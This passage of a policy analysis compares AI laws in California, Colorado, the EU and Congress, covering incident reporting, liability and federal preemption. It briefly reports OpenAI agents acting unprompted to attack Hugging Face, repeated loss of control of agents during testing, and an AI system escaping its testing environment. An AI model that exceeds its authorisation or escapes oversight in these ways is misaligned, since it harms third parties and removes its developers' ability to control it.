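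SB 1047 defined an incident more broadly, to include a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. That would probably have covered the attack, although OpenAI's lawyers could have argued over "demonstrably". Wiener now says Newsom should have accepted the original bill. He has a good case on incident reporting, but legislators could have kept the broader definition after the veto without restoring liability or the shutdown duty.

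After the attack, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen the law. Its August request, described in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), was that the law cover models still in training or evaluation. OpenAI also asked the state to cover "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This wording is narrower than SB 1047's definition, but it would have covered the attack. Constantin calls OpenAI the first major laboratory to seek changes to the law.

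In September Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 sets criteria for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a registry of auditors, which the state must open by 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, warned that they would add to a fragmented set of rules. The two laws regulate auditors and don't appear to require frontier developers to hire one. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) explains that another law from that month requires child safety audits, but only of companion chatbots.

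On 16 November the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. He alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it withheld information from his investigators. He says it answered his subpoenas largely with public information and redacted documents (CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has found (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026).

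The complaint's first page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than any AI rule, but not SB 53. An unfair competition claim can rest on a violation of another statute, so SB 53 could still become part of the case. But in the first big incident after SB 53 took effect, the state had to rely on general law and on OpenAI's own disclosure. Companies had avoided SB 1047's liability rules, but they could still be held liable under general law.

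SB 53 has survived so far, despite the Trump administration's pressure on Congress to override laws like it. Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. Their co-author Cuéllar helped lead Newsom's working group.

### Would a modest law have passed anyway?

The veto clearly shaped SB 53. Newsom announced the working group with the veto, Wiener waited for its report before expanding his bill, and the provisions he added followed the report. The law also omits most of what SB 1047's opponents had attacked, so there is good evidence that the backlash changed its content.

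It is harder to show that California needed the backlash to get a modest law. Newsom wrote in his veto message that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days, so he had no general objection to regulating AI. Leading developers had promised to publish safety frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and by the summer of 2025 the European Union was about to impose comparable duties on many of the same companies. A bill that turned existing promises into law would have required little change from them, and one might well have passed in 2025 or 2026 even if Wiener had never written SB 1047.

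Newsom had little need for an expert group until he vetoed SB 1047 and had to explain what he would do instead. The fight over the bill also made legislators across the country aware of frontier AI, which probably made it easier to find votes for the next attempt. The veto may have brought the law forward by a year or two, and it almost certainly influenced the wording. Whether it also weakened the law depends on whether Newsom would ever have signed a bill with mandatory audits, and he vetoed one in 2024.

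A better test would be a state that passed a modest frontier law without first fighting over a strict one. New York and Illinois don't qualify, because both finished their laws after California had supplied a model to copy or improve on.

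## What happened to the first laws, in Colorado and the European Union?

SB 1047's opponents stopped it before any company had to prepare for it. Colorado and the European Union both adopted broad AI laws in 2024, and the strongest opposition came after adoption but before the main duties took effect. Colorado repealed and replaced its act in May 2026 without enforcing it. Two months later the EU postponed the largest part of its AI Act but left its rules for general-purpose models unchanged.

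This order does not fit neatly with the yardstick, in which organised opposition comes before a government adopts a rule. The first laws were already compromises, so the backlash in both places reopened a bargain. That weakens the case for treating the first law as the proposal and the second as the settlement.

### What Colorado's 2024 act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) targeted "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact resulting from the use of an AI system. Because the definition included impact, a lender whose software turned down older applicants more often without a lawful reason could have broken the law even if nobody intended that result.

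The act covered "high-risk" systems, those that made or substantially influenced decisions about education, jobs, lending, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. Developers and "deployers", the businesses and other bodies using the systems, had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact at least once a year. If either discovered that a system had discriminated, it had to tell the attorney general within 90 days. A company that followed all the steps would be presumed in court to have taken reasonable care, though the attorney general could still try to prove otherwise.

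Some consumer advocates already thought this was too weak. The Colorado Sun (2024) quotes Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who disliked the enforcement provisions and the exemptions for small businesses and trade secrets. He still thought the bill was as good as he could hope for, because he traced its origins to model legislation written by a company that sells hiring software. The software company Workday said it had worked with lawmakers in Connecticut and other states, but not in Colorado. Rodriguez, the Colorado sponsor, acknowledged that Connecticut's bill had influenced his.

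Business groups had opposed the bill before it passed. The Colorado Technology Association called it rushed and warned that consumers could appeal any decision they disliked, because they could not know whether discrimination had caused it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told Governor Jared Polis that small businesses feared lawsuits and compliance costs.

Polis, a Democrat, signed the act "with reservations" on 17 May 2024. Earlier that month he had said he was comfortable with it because it would not take effect for some time, which left room for improvements. The start date of 1 February 2026 let him approve the act's aim without settling the details, and it gave opponents more than twenty months to organise. Connecticut's similar bill failed after the governor reportedly threatened to veto it.

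### Two years of failed repairs

Soon after the signing, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, promised in a letter to revise the act. An attempt to do so failed in the regular session of 2025. When Polis added the subject to a special session that August, legislators introduced four competing bills and more than 150 lobbyists took part, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act*.

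The sponsors announced a deal on a Sunday night, and by Monday morning it had collapsed. The Miami Herald blamed "a howling lobby". The main obstacle was joint and several liability, which would have let an injured person collect the full damages from either the developer or the deployer. Suppose a court awarded a rejected job applicant $100,000 and found the developer 10% at fault. If the employer couldn't pay, the developer might have had to pay all of it.

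The Alamosa Citizen reports that Rodriguez complained the industry would "rather return to" the 2024 law than accept the compromise. Companies had called that law unworkable, but it contained no joint liability clause, and they had reason to expect another delay. Legislators then moved the start date to 30 June 2026. The Colorado Sun (2025) reports that the House vote was 48–14, with all but two of the votes against coming from Democrats, who objected to the delay.

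In October Polis convened a working group. It met in private, and labour and civil rights advocates often faced business and technology representatives. The group agreed unanimously on a framework in March 2026. According to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*, it settled the liability dispute by proposing that developers and deployers each answer for their own share of the fault.

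The resulting bill, SB 189, passed in eight days. The Senate approved it 34–1 and the House 57–6, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Those were wider margins than the 2024 act's 28–7 and 41–22. "Everybody lost and everybody won," Rodriguez told The Colorado Sun (2026).

Polis signed the replacement for the 2024 act on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the old act was still legally due to start on 30 June. But a federal court had temporarily blocked its enforcement in April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and Weiser said he would not enforce it that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

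### The old duties and the new

The table compares the 2024 act with Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*.

| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care | No new duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk programme and yearly impact assessments | Required of most deployers | None |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovery | None |
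| What developers tell deployers | Uses, limits, training data and how they tested for bias | Uses, limits, categories of training data and instructions |
| Notice before a decision | Yes, with a description of the system | Yes, and a prominent public notice is enough |
| After a decision against someone | Main reasons, a chance to correct data, and an appeal with human review if technically feasible | The tool's role, explained within 30 days, a chance to correct data, and human review if commercially reasonable |
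| Small deployers | Those with fewer than 50 staff could avoid several duties | No exemption for size |
| Time to fix a violation | A defence for companies that found and fixed the problem themselves | 60 days after a notice, until 2030, but not guaranteed for knowing or repeated violations |
| Who can enforce it | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

This meets condition (c), because each side got something the other had resisted. In 2024 the technology association had objected to appeals, but a narrower right of appeal survives. Labour and consumer groups also gained a clause stating that developers can be liable under existing discrimination law for uses they intended or marketed. Another clause voids contract terms that make one company pay for another's discrimination. Companies no longer have to do the assessments, and they have time to correct mistakes.

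The new act is narrower in some respects but broader in others. It applies to any technology that processes personal data and materially influences a covered decision, whether or not it counts as AI. The Chamber's concern for small businesses led to lighter duties, but those duties now apply to companies of every size. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares the act with California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which start on the same day. California's rules cover only systems that replace human judgment, whereas Colorado's also cover those that assist it.

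The biggest loss for consumer groups is that the act no longer requires anyone to look for discrimination. A rejected applicant will learn that software played a part, but can't tell whether the software rejects similar people more often, because that takes data on many applicants. The applicant could sue under ordinary discrimination law and ask for the data, but would first need a reason to suspect discrimination. The Colorado AFL-CIO, a labour federation, also complained about the missing analyses. Its director told legislators the bill "may be the best we can do right now", according to The Sum & Substance's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing*.

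The argument has since moved to the attorney general's draft rules, which appeared on 6 October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the rules impose no duties until at least twelve months after their final publication. The privacy group EPIC and two allies asked for stronger rules at the same stage. Javier Mabrey, a Democratic legislator, has promised a stricter bill in 2027 that would let consumers sue.

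### How Europe came to regulate general models

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI by use. It banned a few uses, put strict duties on high-risk ones such as hiring and credit scoring, and required transparency for some others. It had no category for a model without a fixed purpose. Member governments began discussing such models later that year, and in December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared, they agreed on a position that left most of the details to later rules. The problem predated ChatGPT, but ChatGPT made it much harder to put off.

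In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed placing duties directly on developers of foundation models, which are large models that other companies can adapt to many tasks. Developers would have to test their models, reduce foreseeable risks and disclose information about copyrighted training data. By October negotiators for Parliament and national governments were moving towards a tiered scheme, with the heaviest duties for the most powerful models.

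The talks broke down at a technical meeting on 10 November. France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators saw nothing left to discuss. The three governments then circulated a paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation". Under a code of conduct that initially carried no penalties, developers would publish model cards, which are standard descriptions of what a model can do and where it fails.

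Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg had lobbied against the rules. They wanted the law to regulate uses of AI, and argued that requirements on models would hold back Europe's few challengers while the leading American companies could easily afford to comply. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a shareholder who had been France's digital minister until 2022. Aleph Alpha announced a funding round of about $500 million in the week of the breakdown.

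The argument has some merit, because testing and paperwork cost a small developer proportionately more. But exempting models would have passed the burden to the businesses that build products on them. Many of those businesses are also European, and most can't inspect the model.

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, after three days of talks. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have to provide documentation and respect copyright, with some relief for open-source models. Developers of models above the 10^25 threshold would also have heavier safety duties. Parliament won binding duties backed by fines. The three governments kept the upper tier small, and companies could show compliance through a code of practice.

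President Macron criticised the deal within days, but EU governments approved it unanimously in February 2024. Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed members of the European Parliament who had heard Mistral described as Europe's independent alternative.

This part of the European story fits the yardstick, with events in the expected order. Parliament published a text, a company founded after the original proposal joined the opposition, and the final law combined elements from both sides. But as with the open-source exemption, ordinary bargaining between governments and Parliament would probably have produced a mixture anyway.

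### The Code of Practice

The deal left the details to the code, which the Commission's AI Office organised. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the process from September 2024, and independent experts led the drafting. The experts published three drafts and missed the May 2025 deadline. The final version came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

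The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that the large model developers, mostly American, had special workshops with the drafters while most other participants had much less access. Critics also objected that the third draft no longer required developers to assess some risks, including large-scale discrimination, and listed them as optional instead. The American government separately pressed the Commission to drop the code.

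The complaint about access is well founded, but it is harder to show that access changed the text. The drafters needed technical information that only developers had, and a code explaining a law can't ask for much more than the law does. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. The American companies evidently didn't all want the same thing, and at least one didn't get what it wanted.

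### What the EU changed in 2026

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act's main duties for two years. The Commission refused, but on 19 November it proposed delaying the high-risk rules, explaining that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) followed in July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the regulation delays key obligations, eases requirements for some types of business and bans more practices. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide, counts eleven changes. The regulation doesn't record who asked for each change, so the last column of the table is based on public positions and can't reflect private lobbying.

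| Part of the AI Act | What happened in 2026 | Who pressed for it |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | Delayed 16 months, to December 2027 | European companies, then the Commission |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | Delayed 12 months, to August 2028 | The same |
| AI in machinery | Requirements moved into machinery law, due by August 2028 | Mainly German industry and the German government |
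| Prohibited practices | Existing bans kept and two added, against sexual images made without consent and child abuse material | Parliament and member governments |
| Transparency, such as labelling AI content | Kept from August 2026, with a limited exception | – |
| General-purpose models | Duties kept | – |

The machinery change was added after the Commission made its proposal. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a proposal to amend the AI Act and a civil aviation regulation, while the title of the final law also lists the machinery regulation. The new bans weren't in the proposal either, and followed the scandal of early 2026, when people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexual images of real women and children.

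The Commission also wanted to drop the duty to register systems that a company has itself judged not to be high-risk, but Parliament and the governments resisted. This makes the amendment look more like a second bargain than a simple retreat. Companies got more time, while the cautious side kept the rules on general models and gained two bans. But the delay could be extended, as Colorado's was, and nobody will know whether the high-risk rules have survived until they take effect.

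### Does it matter that the backlash came late?

When a backlash comes after a law has passed, the law still stands if talks fail. California had no frontier law after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so supporters had to accept whatever he would sign. In Colorado, the 2024 act would have taken effect without a deal. That should have strengthened Rodriguez's position, and it may explain why notice, correction and human review survived. But repeated delays made the threat of the act taking effect weaker, and by the spring of 2026 the court order and Weiser's decision had removed most of what remained of it.

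The late backlash also came before either set of rules had been tried. Companies in Colorado had never done an impact assessment under the state's act, and companies in Europe had never run a high-risk system under the AI Act's duties. The two sides were arguing over cost estimates that neither could check. Jacobs and Weaver's concept of self-undermining feedback doesn't quite describe this, because in their account a policy loses support as people experience its effects.

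The yardstick still works for this order of events if each enacted law counts as a new starting point. Colorado's 2024 act then fails condition (d) by three days. That margin is too small to mean much, but the act never took effect, so it could hardly have passed in any serious sense. The 2026 act starts its own two-year count. The EU's rules on general models pass if the count starts when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and they survived an amendment that could easily have weakened them.

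### Why did Colorado replace its law and the EU keep part of its own?

The number of approvals needed to change a law could explain why the EU changed its law less than Colorado did, but not why it acted faster. In Colorado, Democrats controlled both chambers, and the governor, also a Democrat, wanted changes. In the EU, only the Commission can propose a law, and a majority of Parliament and a large majority of the governments must agree to it. Yet the EU adopted its amendment in under eight months, while Colorado took two years and three bills failed there in 2025. Lobbyists in Colorado could in effect block bills, although they had no formal veto.

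Costs to local firms fit the evidence better. Colorado's act covered ordinary employers, banks, hospitals and schools, which could complain to their own legislators. The Gazette reports that a technology company leaving the state had cited the law as a concern. The company was evidently Palantir, which moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami. The EU postponed its high-risk rules, which also fall on local manufacturers and employers. Its general-model rules fall mostly on American developers. Local costs can therefore explain differences within the EU as well as between the EU and Colorado. But they don't explain why the general-model rules passed in 2023, when Mistral and Aleph Alpha had three large governments on their side.

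Outside pressure explains less than it seems to. The law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the rewrite to worries about overregulation, as seen in the Trump administration's campaign against state laws and the EU's delay. Some of the dates don't fit that explanation, since Polis had called his working group two months before Trump's order on state AI laws, and the group finished in March, before xAI sued and the Justice Department joined the case. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) notes that the rewrite left out a diversity provision the department had challenged. But that provision was an exception to the ban on algorithmic discrimination, so it would have disappeared with the ban anyway. In Europe, the American government and companies pushed hard against the code and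 the rules on general-purpose models, but the duties stayed.

A fourth possible explanation is timing. None of the duties that Colorado repealed or the EU postponed had taken effect. When the EU's amendment passed, its duties on general-purpose models had applied for almost a year, and its first bans for longer. Companies had already hired staff and written their documents, and those that had complied had less reason to want the duties gone. Steptoe, a law firm, stresses that the amendment doesn't suspend duties that already apply. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also fits this explanation.

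Two cases aren't enough to distinguish the last explanation from the one about local firms, because the rules already in force were largely those that cost local firms least. A better test would be a rule that was in force and costly to local firms. The closest European example is the duty to make sure staff understand the AI they use, which has applied to businesses across the EU since February 2025. The Commission proposed taking that duty off companies, which favours the explanation about local costs. But *Digital Omnibus on AI* concludes that the final law rolled back nothing already in force, which favours the last explanation.

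The cases aren't fully independent either. Colorado used some of the same categories as the EU, including high-risk systems and deployers, and opponents in Denver pointed to Europe as a warning. Both cases suggest that a distant start date makes a law easier to pass and easier to reopen. Colorado's replacement leaves much less time, about seven and a half months between signature and start. If it takes effect on 1 January, and Mabrey's stricter bill and the Chamber's request for more time both fail, that will be some evidence that rules are harder to change once they are in force.

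## Why has Congress not settled whether federal law should override state law?

Companies that dislike a state's AI law can fight it in that state, as they did in California and Colorado, or they can ask Congress to override all such laws at once. Supporters in Congress have been trying to pass an override since May 2025. Their proposals have grown narrower and offered more in return, but Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026.

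The most likely reason is that failed talks hurt one side more than the other. Without a deal, state laws stay in force and states pass more of them, so anyone who wants states to keep their power can refuse an offer without losing much. The companies, meanwhile, get no relief from those laws.

### A ban with nothing in return

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI regulation to President Trump's tax and spending bill. The provision included no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. The House passed the bill 215 to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, then said she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress opposing the moratorium, as did 17 Republican governors.

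Supporters of the moratorium put it in a budget bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, where most others need 60 votes to end debate. Budget bills have to deal with money, so Ted Cruz, the chair of the Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband funds. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians. Cruz offered to shorten the moratorium from ten years to five and to exempt laws on child safety and personal likeness that did not burden AI systems too heavily. She accepted, then withdrew after deciding that the exemptions were too weak. On 1 July the Senate struck the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

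The 99–1 vote makes the Senate look more united than it was. Even Cruz voted with the majority. Once the deal had collapsed, senators who liked the idea had nothing to gain by voting for a provision that was going to lose. Blackburn seems to have objected to the terms more than to overriding state law. She later drafted her own bill, which Mondaq's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* describes as overriding certain state AI laws while giving developers a duty to "prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users".

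Supporters soon tried again. GovInfo's *States*, an index to the Congressional Record, lists a House bill of 16 September 2025 that combined a moratorium with a national framework. In November House leaders considered adding preemption to the defence bill. Because Congress passes that bill every year, members use it to carry measures that would struggle alone. Trump urged House leaders to add preemption, but members of both parties objected. In early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defence bill would not include it.

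### The order of 11 December 2025

Trump then acted without Congress by issuing an executive order, which can't cancel a state law but can direct federal lawyers and money. The order required the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court, for instance by arguing that they interfere with interstate commerce. It also required the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome state laws and to deny some broadband money to states that had them.

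The order also asked Trump's advisers to draft a federal law. Their draft could not override state laws on child safety, most state rules on data centres, or how state governments buy and use AI. These exceptions applied only to the proposed law, so the task force could still sue over a state child safety law.

States kept legislating. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Illinois legislators had passed their frontier bill almost unanimously, and that both Republican-led and Democratic-led states had restricted how chatbots interact with children. The Illinois sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, responded to Trump's threat by saying "we're pretty independent".

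### Three years of preemption in exchange for audits

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan made a more serious offer to defenders of state laws. Their discussion draft would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, but states could still regulate how people and businesses used them. In return, developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish safety plans and undergo outside audits, and would face penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

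In *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), Trahan's office described the draft as raising the best state rules to national standards. State attorneys general would still enforce them. The office acknowledged that the draft would override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks. It called the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois "federalized", but Roll Call found nothing in the draft to distinguish this from preemption.

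Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), complained that the draft turned the state "floor" into "a federal ceiling", meaning that states could not set stricter rules. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, made the same complaint. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

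A reasonable defence of the draft was that most states had no frontier law and three years is a short time. But people in other states already had some of the benefit of California's law, because they could read the safety plans that companies published under it.

Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, met resistance in her own state and party. ARI had started advertising against preemption in Massachusetts before she released the draft, and Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) describes opposition from the state's progressives. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) lists labour unions and consumer advocates among the opponents and reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

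Some of those Democrats had a reason to wait for the November election. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that a panel of House Democrats was already considering which AI policies to pursue if the party won. Under Sabatier's coalition framework, a deal is likely only when neither side sees a better chance elsewhere, and in June 2026 the Democrats could see a better chance in the election five months away.

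### Narrower, but with no end date

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. The bill would override state law in only three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. California's law on training data would probably survive, and the bill expressly protects state rules on minors, AI use and government purchasing. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue violators.

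The new bill was also stricter with developers. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a blog post, notes that the deadline for reporting incidents fell from 15 days to 72 hours. Loss of control of a frontier model would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, so the bill would probably have covered OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which California officials had found fell outside SB 53. On this point, the federal rule would protect people better than the state rule it would displace.

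The July bill also dropped the June draft's three-year limit, so a state that opposed the override could no longer wait for it to expire in 2029 and would have to persuade Congress to change it. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also objected that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. The June draft had protected them from retaliation, but Trahan and Obernolte carried over only the parts that dealt with the Commerce Department, which may be why this protection disappeared.

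The bill fails Steinhauser's test on several points. Section 9, which covers state laws, has no start date, so it would apply on enactment, while large developers would have a year to publish their safety plans. During that year, they might be bound by neither state nor federal rules. Section 9 would also stop states from requiring incident reports about any AI model, but the U.S. House of Representatives text requires them only for models above 10^26 FLOPs. If thieves stole the weights of a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOPs, no law aimed at AI developers could make the company report it. Similarly, a state could not order an audit of a frontier developer that had spent $800 million on AI over three years, and the federal audit duty would not cover that developer either, because it starts at $1 billion.

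Lawyers would probably also argue over the ban on "new substantive obligations". California could argue that its law, SB 53, is not new because it predates the bill. But the summary from Trahan's office lists SB 53, along with the New York and Illinois laws, among the statutes the clause targets.

Developers would also gain limits on the government's power to suspend models, which they had badly wanted since June, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models offline. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for no more than 45 days, and would have to justify the order at a hearing if the company asked for one. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on fresh findings. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the same grounds. An administration might still cite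 different grounds, such as ordinary export control.

The July bill was received much more warmly than the June draft. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft because its preemption reached too far, called the bill the best proposal so far. In *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, Trahan's office credits the change to seven weeks of feedback. Another of its releases, *What They're Saying*, collects praise from groups as far apart as Encode AI and the conservative Alliance for a Better Future. Several of the people quoted still wanted changes, and one research institute asked that state laws not lapse until their federal replacements were ready.

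Approval from outside groups did not get the bill to a vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Even less contentious measures moved slowly, including a separate Obernolte bill to put the federal AI standards office into law, which House Science approved in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Preemption therefore can't be the only obstacle, since House leaders had not made room for AI bills of any kind.

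### After the election

On 3 November Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, starting in January 2027. Sixteen days later Trahan released a revision of the FRONTIER Act that lets states keep laws stronger than the federal rules. It also requires the Senate to confirm the official who would run the scheme, fixing a weakness that the blog post *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* had pointed out in the July text.

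On the same day, two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the rival SAFE AI Act. In her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy said the bill would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards, so at least one Republican also wanted to protect state power.

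Both bills would now let states go further, so the disagreement is now about who checks the companies. The FRONTIER Act would rely on private verification organisations that the government licenses and developers hire. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. Private verifiers can expand faster and pay better, but they depend on the industry for their income. Government evaluators don't have that conflict of interest, but CAISI, the existing federal testing body, would need far more staff.

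Congress has not settled which committees would decide the question. Beyer said that the SAFE AI Act's sponsors were still taking advice and working with the committees responsible, and the FRONTIER Act had already gone to two House committees. Senators also disagree about whether to create an AI committee. A single committee could write one coherent bill, but existing chairs would lose some of their power, and a fight over that could use up months of the new Congress. All pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

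### Argument, lobbying or seats?

| Proposal | What states would lose | What developers would accept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Enforcement of most AI regulation, for ten years | Nothing | The Senate struck it |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Rules on developing models, for three years | Safety plans and audits | The sponsors rewrote it |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Three kinds of rule on catastrophic risk, with no end date | The same, with faster incident reports and emergency orders | Not passed |
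| Revision, November 2026 | Little or nothing where their rules are stronger | Similar duties | Not passed |

The best evidence that argument can move the dispute comes from July, when Public Knowledge objected to the breadth of the override, the sponsors narrowed it, and the group changed its position, all before anyone voted. This account comes from the sponsors, who have an interest in looking responsive, but the two texts do differ in the way Public Knowledge had asked. Events may also have helped. In *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, the July release from Trahan's office, one sponsor cites an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that same week.

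Lobbying is harder to judge because the important meetings are private. On the public record, opponents of preemption did better with letters and local advertisements than the industry did with far more money. Leading the Future has still not won the federal framework it wants. But blocking a bill in Congress is much easier than passing one, so this comparison overstates how effective the opponents were.

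The change in seats explains the sponsors' reversal in November better than either of the other explanations. Critics had argued since 4 June that federal law should set a floor instead of a ceiling, but in July the sponsors kept a ceiling, though a smaller one. They gave it up only after the election changed the balance of power, when the critics' argument was still the same. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the Hugging Face attack and the September warnings also came between June and November. The prospect of the election may also have mattered, since Trahan knew in July that her party might soon control the House.

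The election is therefore a rival explanation to backlash and compromise, because an election changes who sets the agenda, usually for reasons that have little to do with the proposal. If the change in seats caused the change in terms, the terms would probably have changed in November even if ARI had never bought an advertisement, and a Republican victory might have brought the ceiling back. A campaigner who credited the advertisements would expect the same campaign to work in a year when the other party wins.

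Even a mixed law in 2027 would not show which of the two explanations is right. Democrats will need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and Trump can veto the bill. Almost any bill that passes will therefore contain something for each side, with or without a backlash. It would be more useful to see the terms change while control of Congress and the White House stayed the same, as happened in July 2026.

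### What a hybrid would look like

The most plausible hybrid settlement is a federal floor with limited preemption. Every frontier developer would meet national minimum duties, and states could add stronger ones. Only the federal rule would apply in a few areas where fifty state versions would be expensive and protect nobody, such as the form and deadline for incident reports. The table shows what a state could do under each design. The last column is an illustration, not text from any sponsor.

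| A state wants to require | June draft | July bill | Pure floor | Floor with limited preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports within 24 hours | No, for three years | No | Yes | No, one federal deadline |
| Audits of a frontier developer that spent $800 million | No, for three years | No | Yes | Yes |
| Summaries of training data | No, for three years | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on children's chatbots | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

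SB 53's clause accepting an equivalent federal standard is a version of this idea. It is an easy way to give companies one set of paperwork without taking power from the states.

A federal floor would give companies much less than the single national rule they asked for, because states could still add their own rules. Companies might accept a floor anyway if they expected a credible federal law to make state legislators lose interest, or if the alternative was several states going further than Illinois. So far the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois are similar enough that waiting has done the companies little harm. The White House has less reason to accept a floor, since Trump's December order promised to remove the patchwork of state laws and a floor would keep most of it.

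Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. Both could happen only if the federal standard sets a minimum that states can exceed. Trump would have to sign a law that leaves California's SB 53 in force, or Congress would have to override his veto.

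## Did earlier technology disputes follow the same course?

Historians and courts have documented the courses of four earlier disputes well enough to compare them with the yardstick: net neutrality, encryption, recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research. Only gain-of-function research produced a rule that meets all four conditions, and a president later reopened it. Congress has spent a year and a half failing to settle whether federal law should override state AI laws. It left net neutrality, the question of whether internet providers may block or slow some traffic, open for much longer, and federal policy changed direction under three presidents in a row.

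### Net neutrality swung until a court stopped it

In 2015, under President Obama, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) put broadband in the legal category that covers telephone companies and banned providers from blocking or discriminating against lawful content. In late 2017, under President Trump, it reversed both decisions. In April 2024, under President Biden, it restored the rules in a 3–2 party-line vote, according to the Associated Press' *Net neutrality restored as FCC votes to regulate internet providers*.

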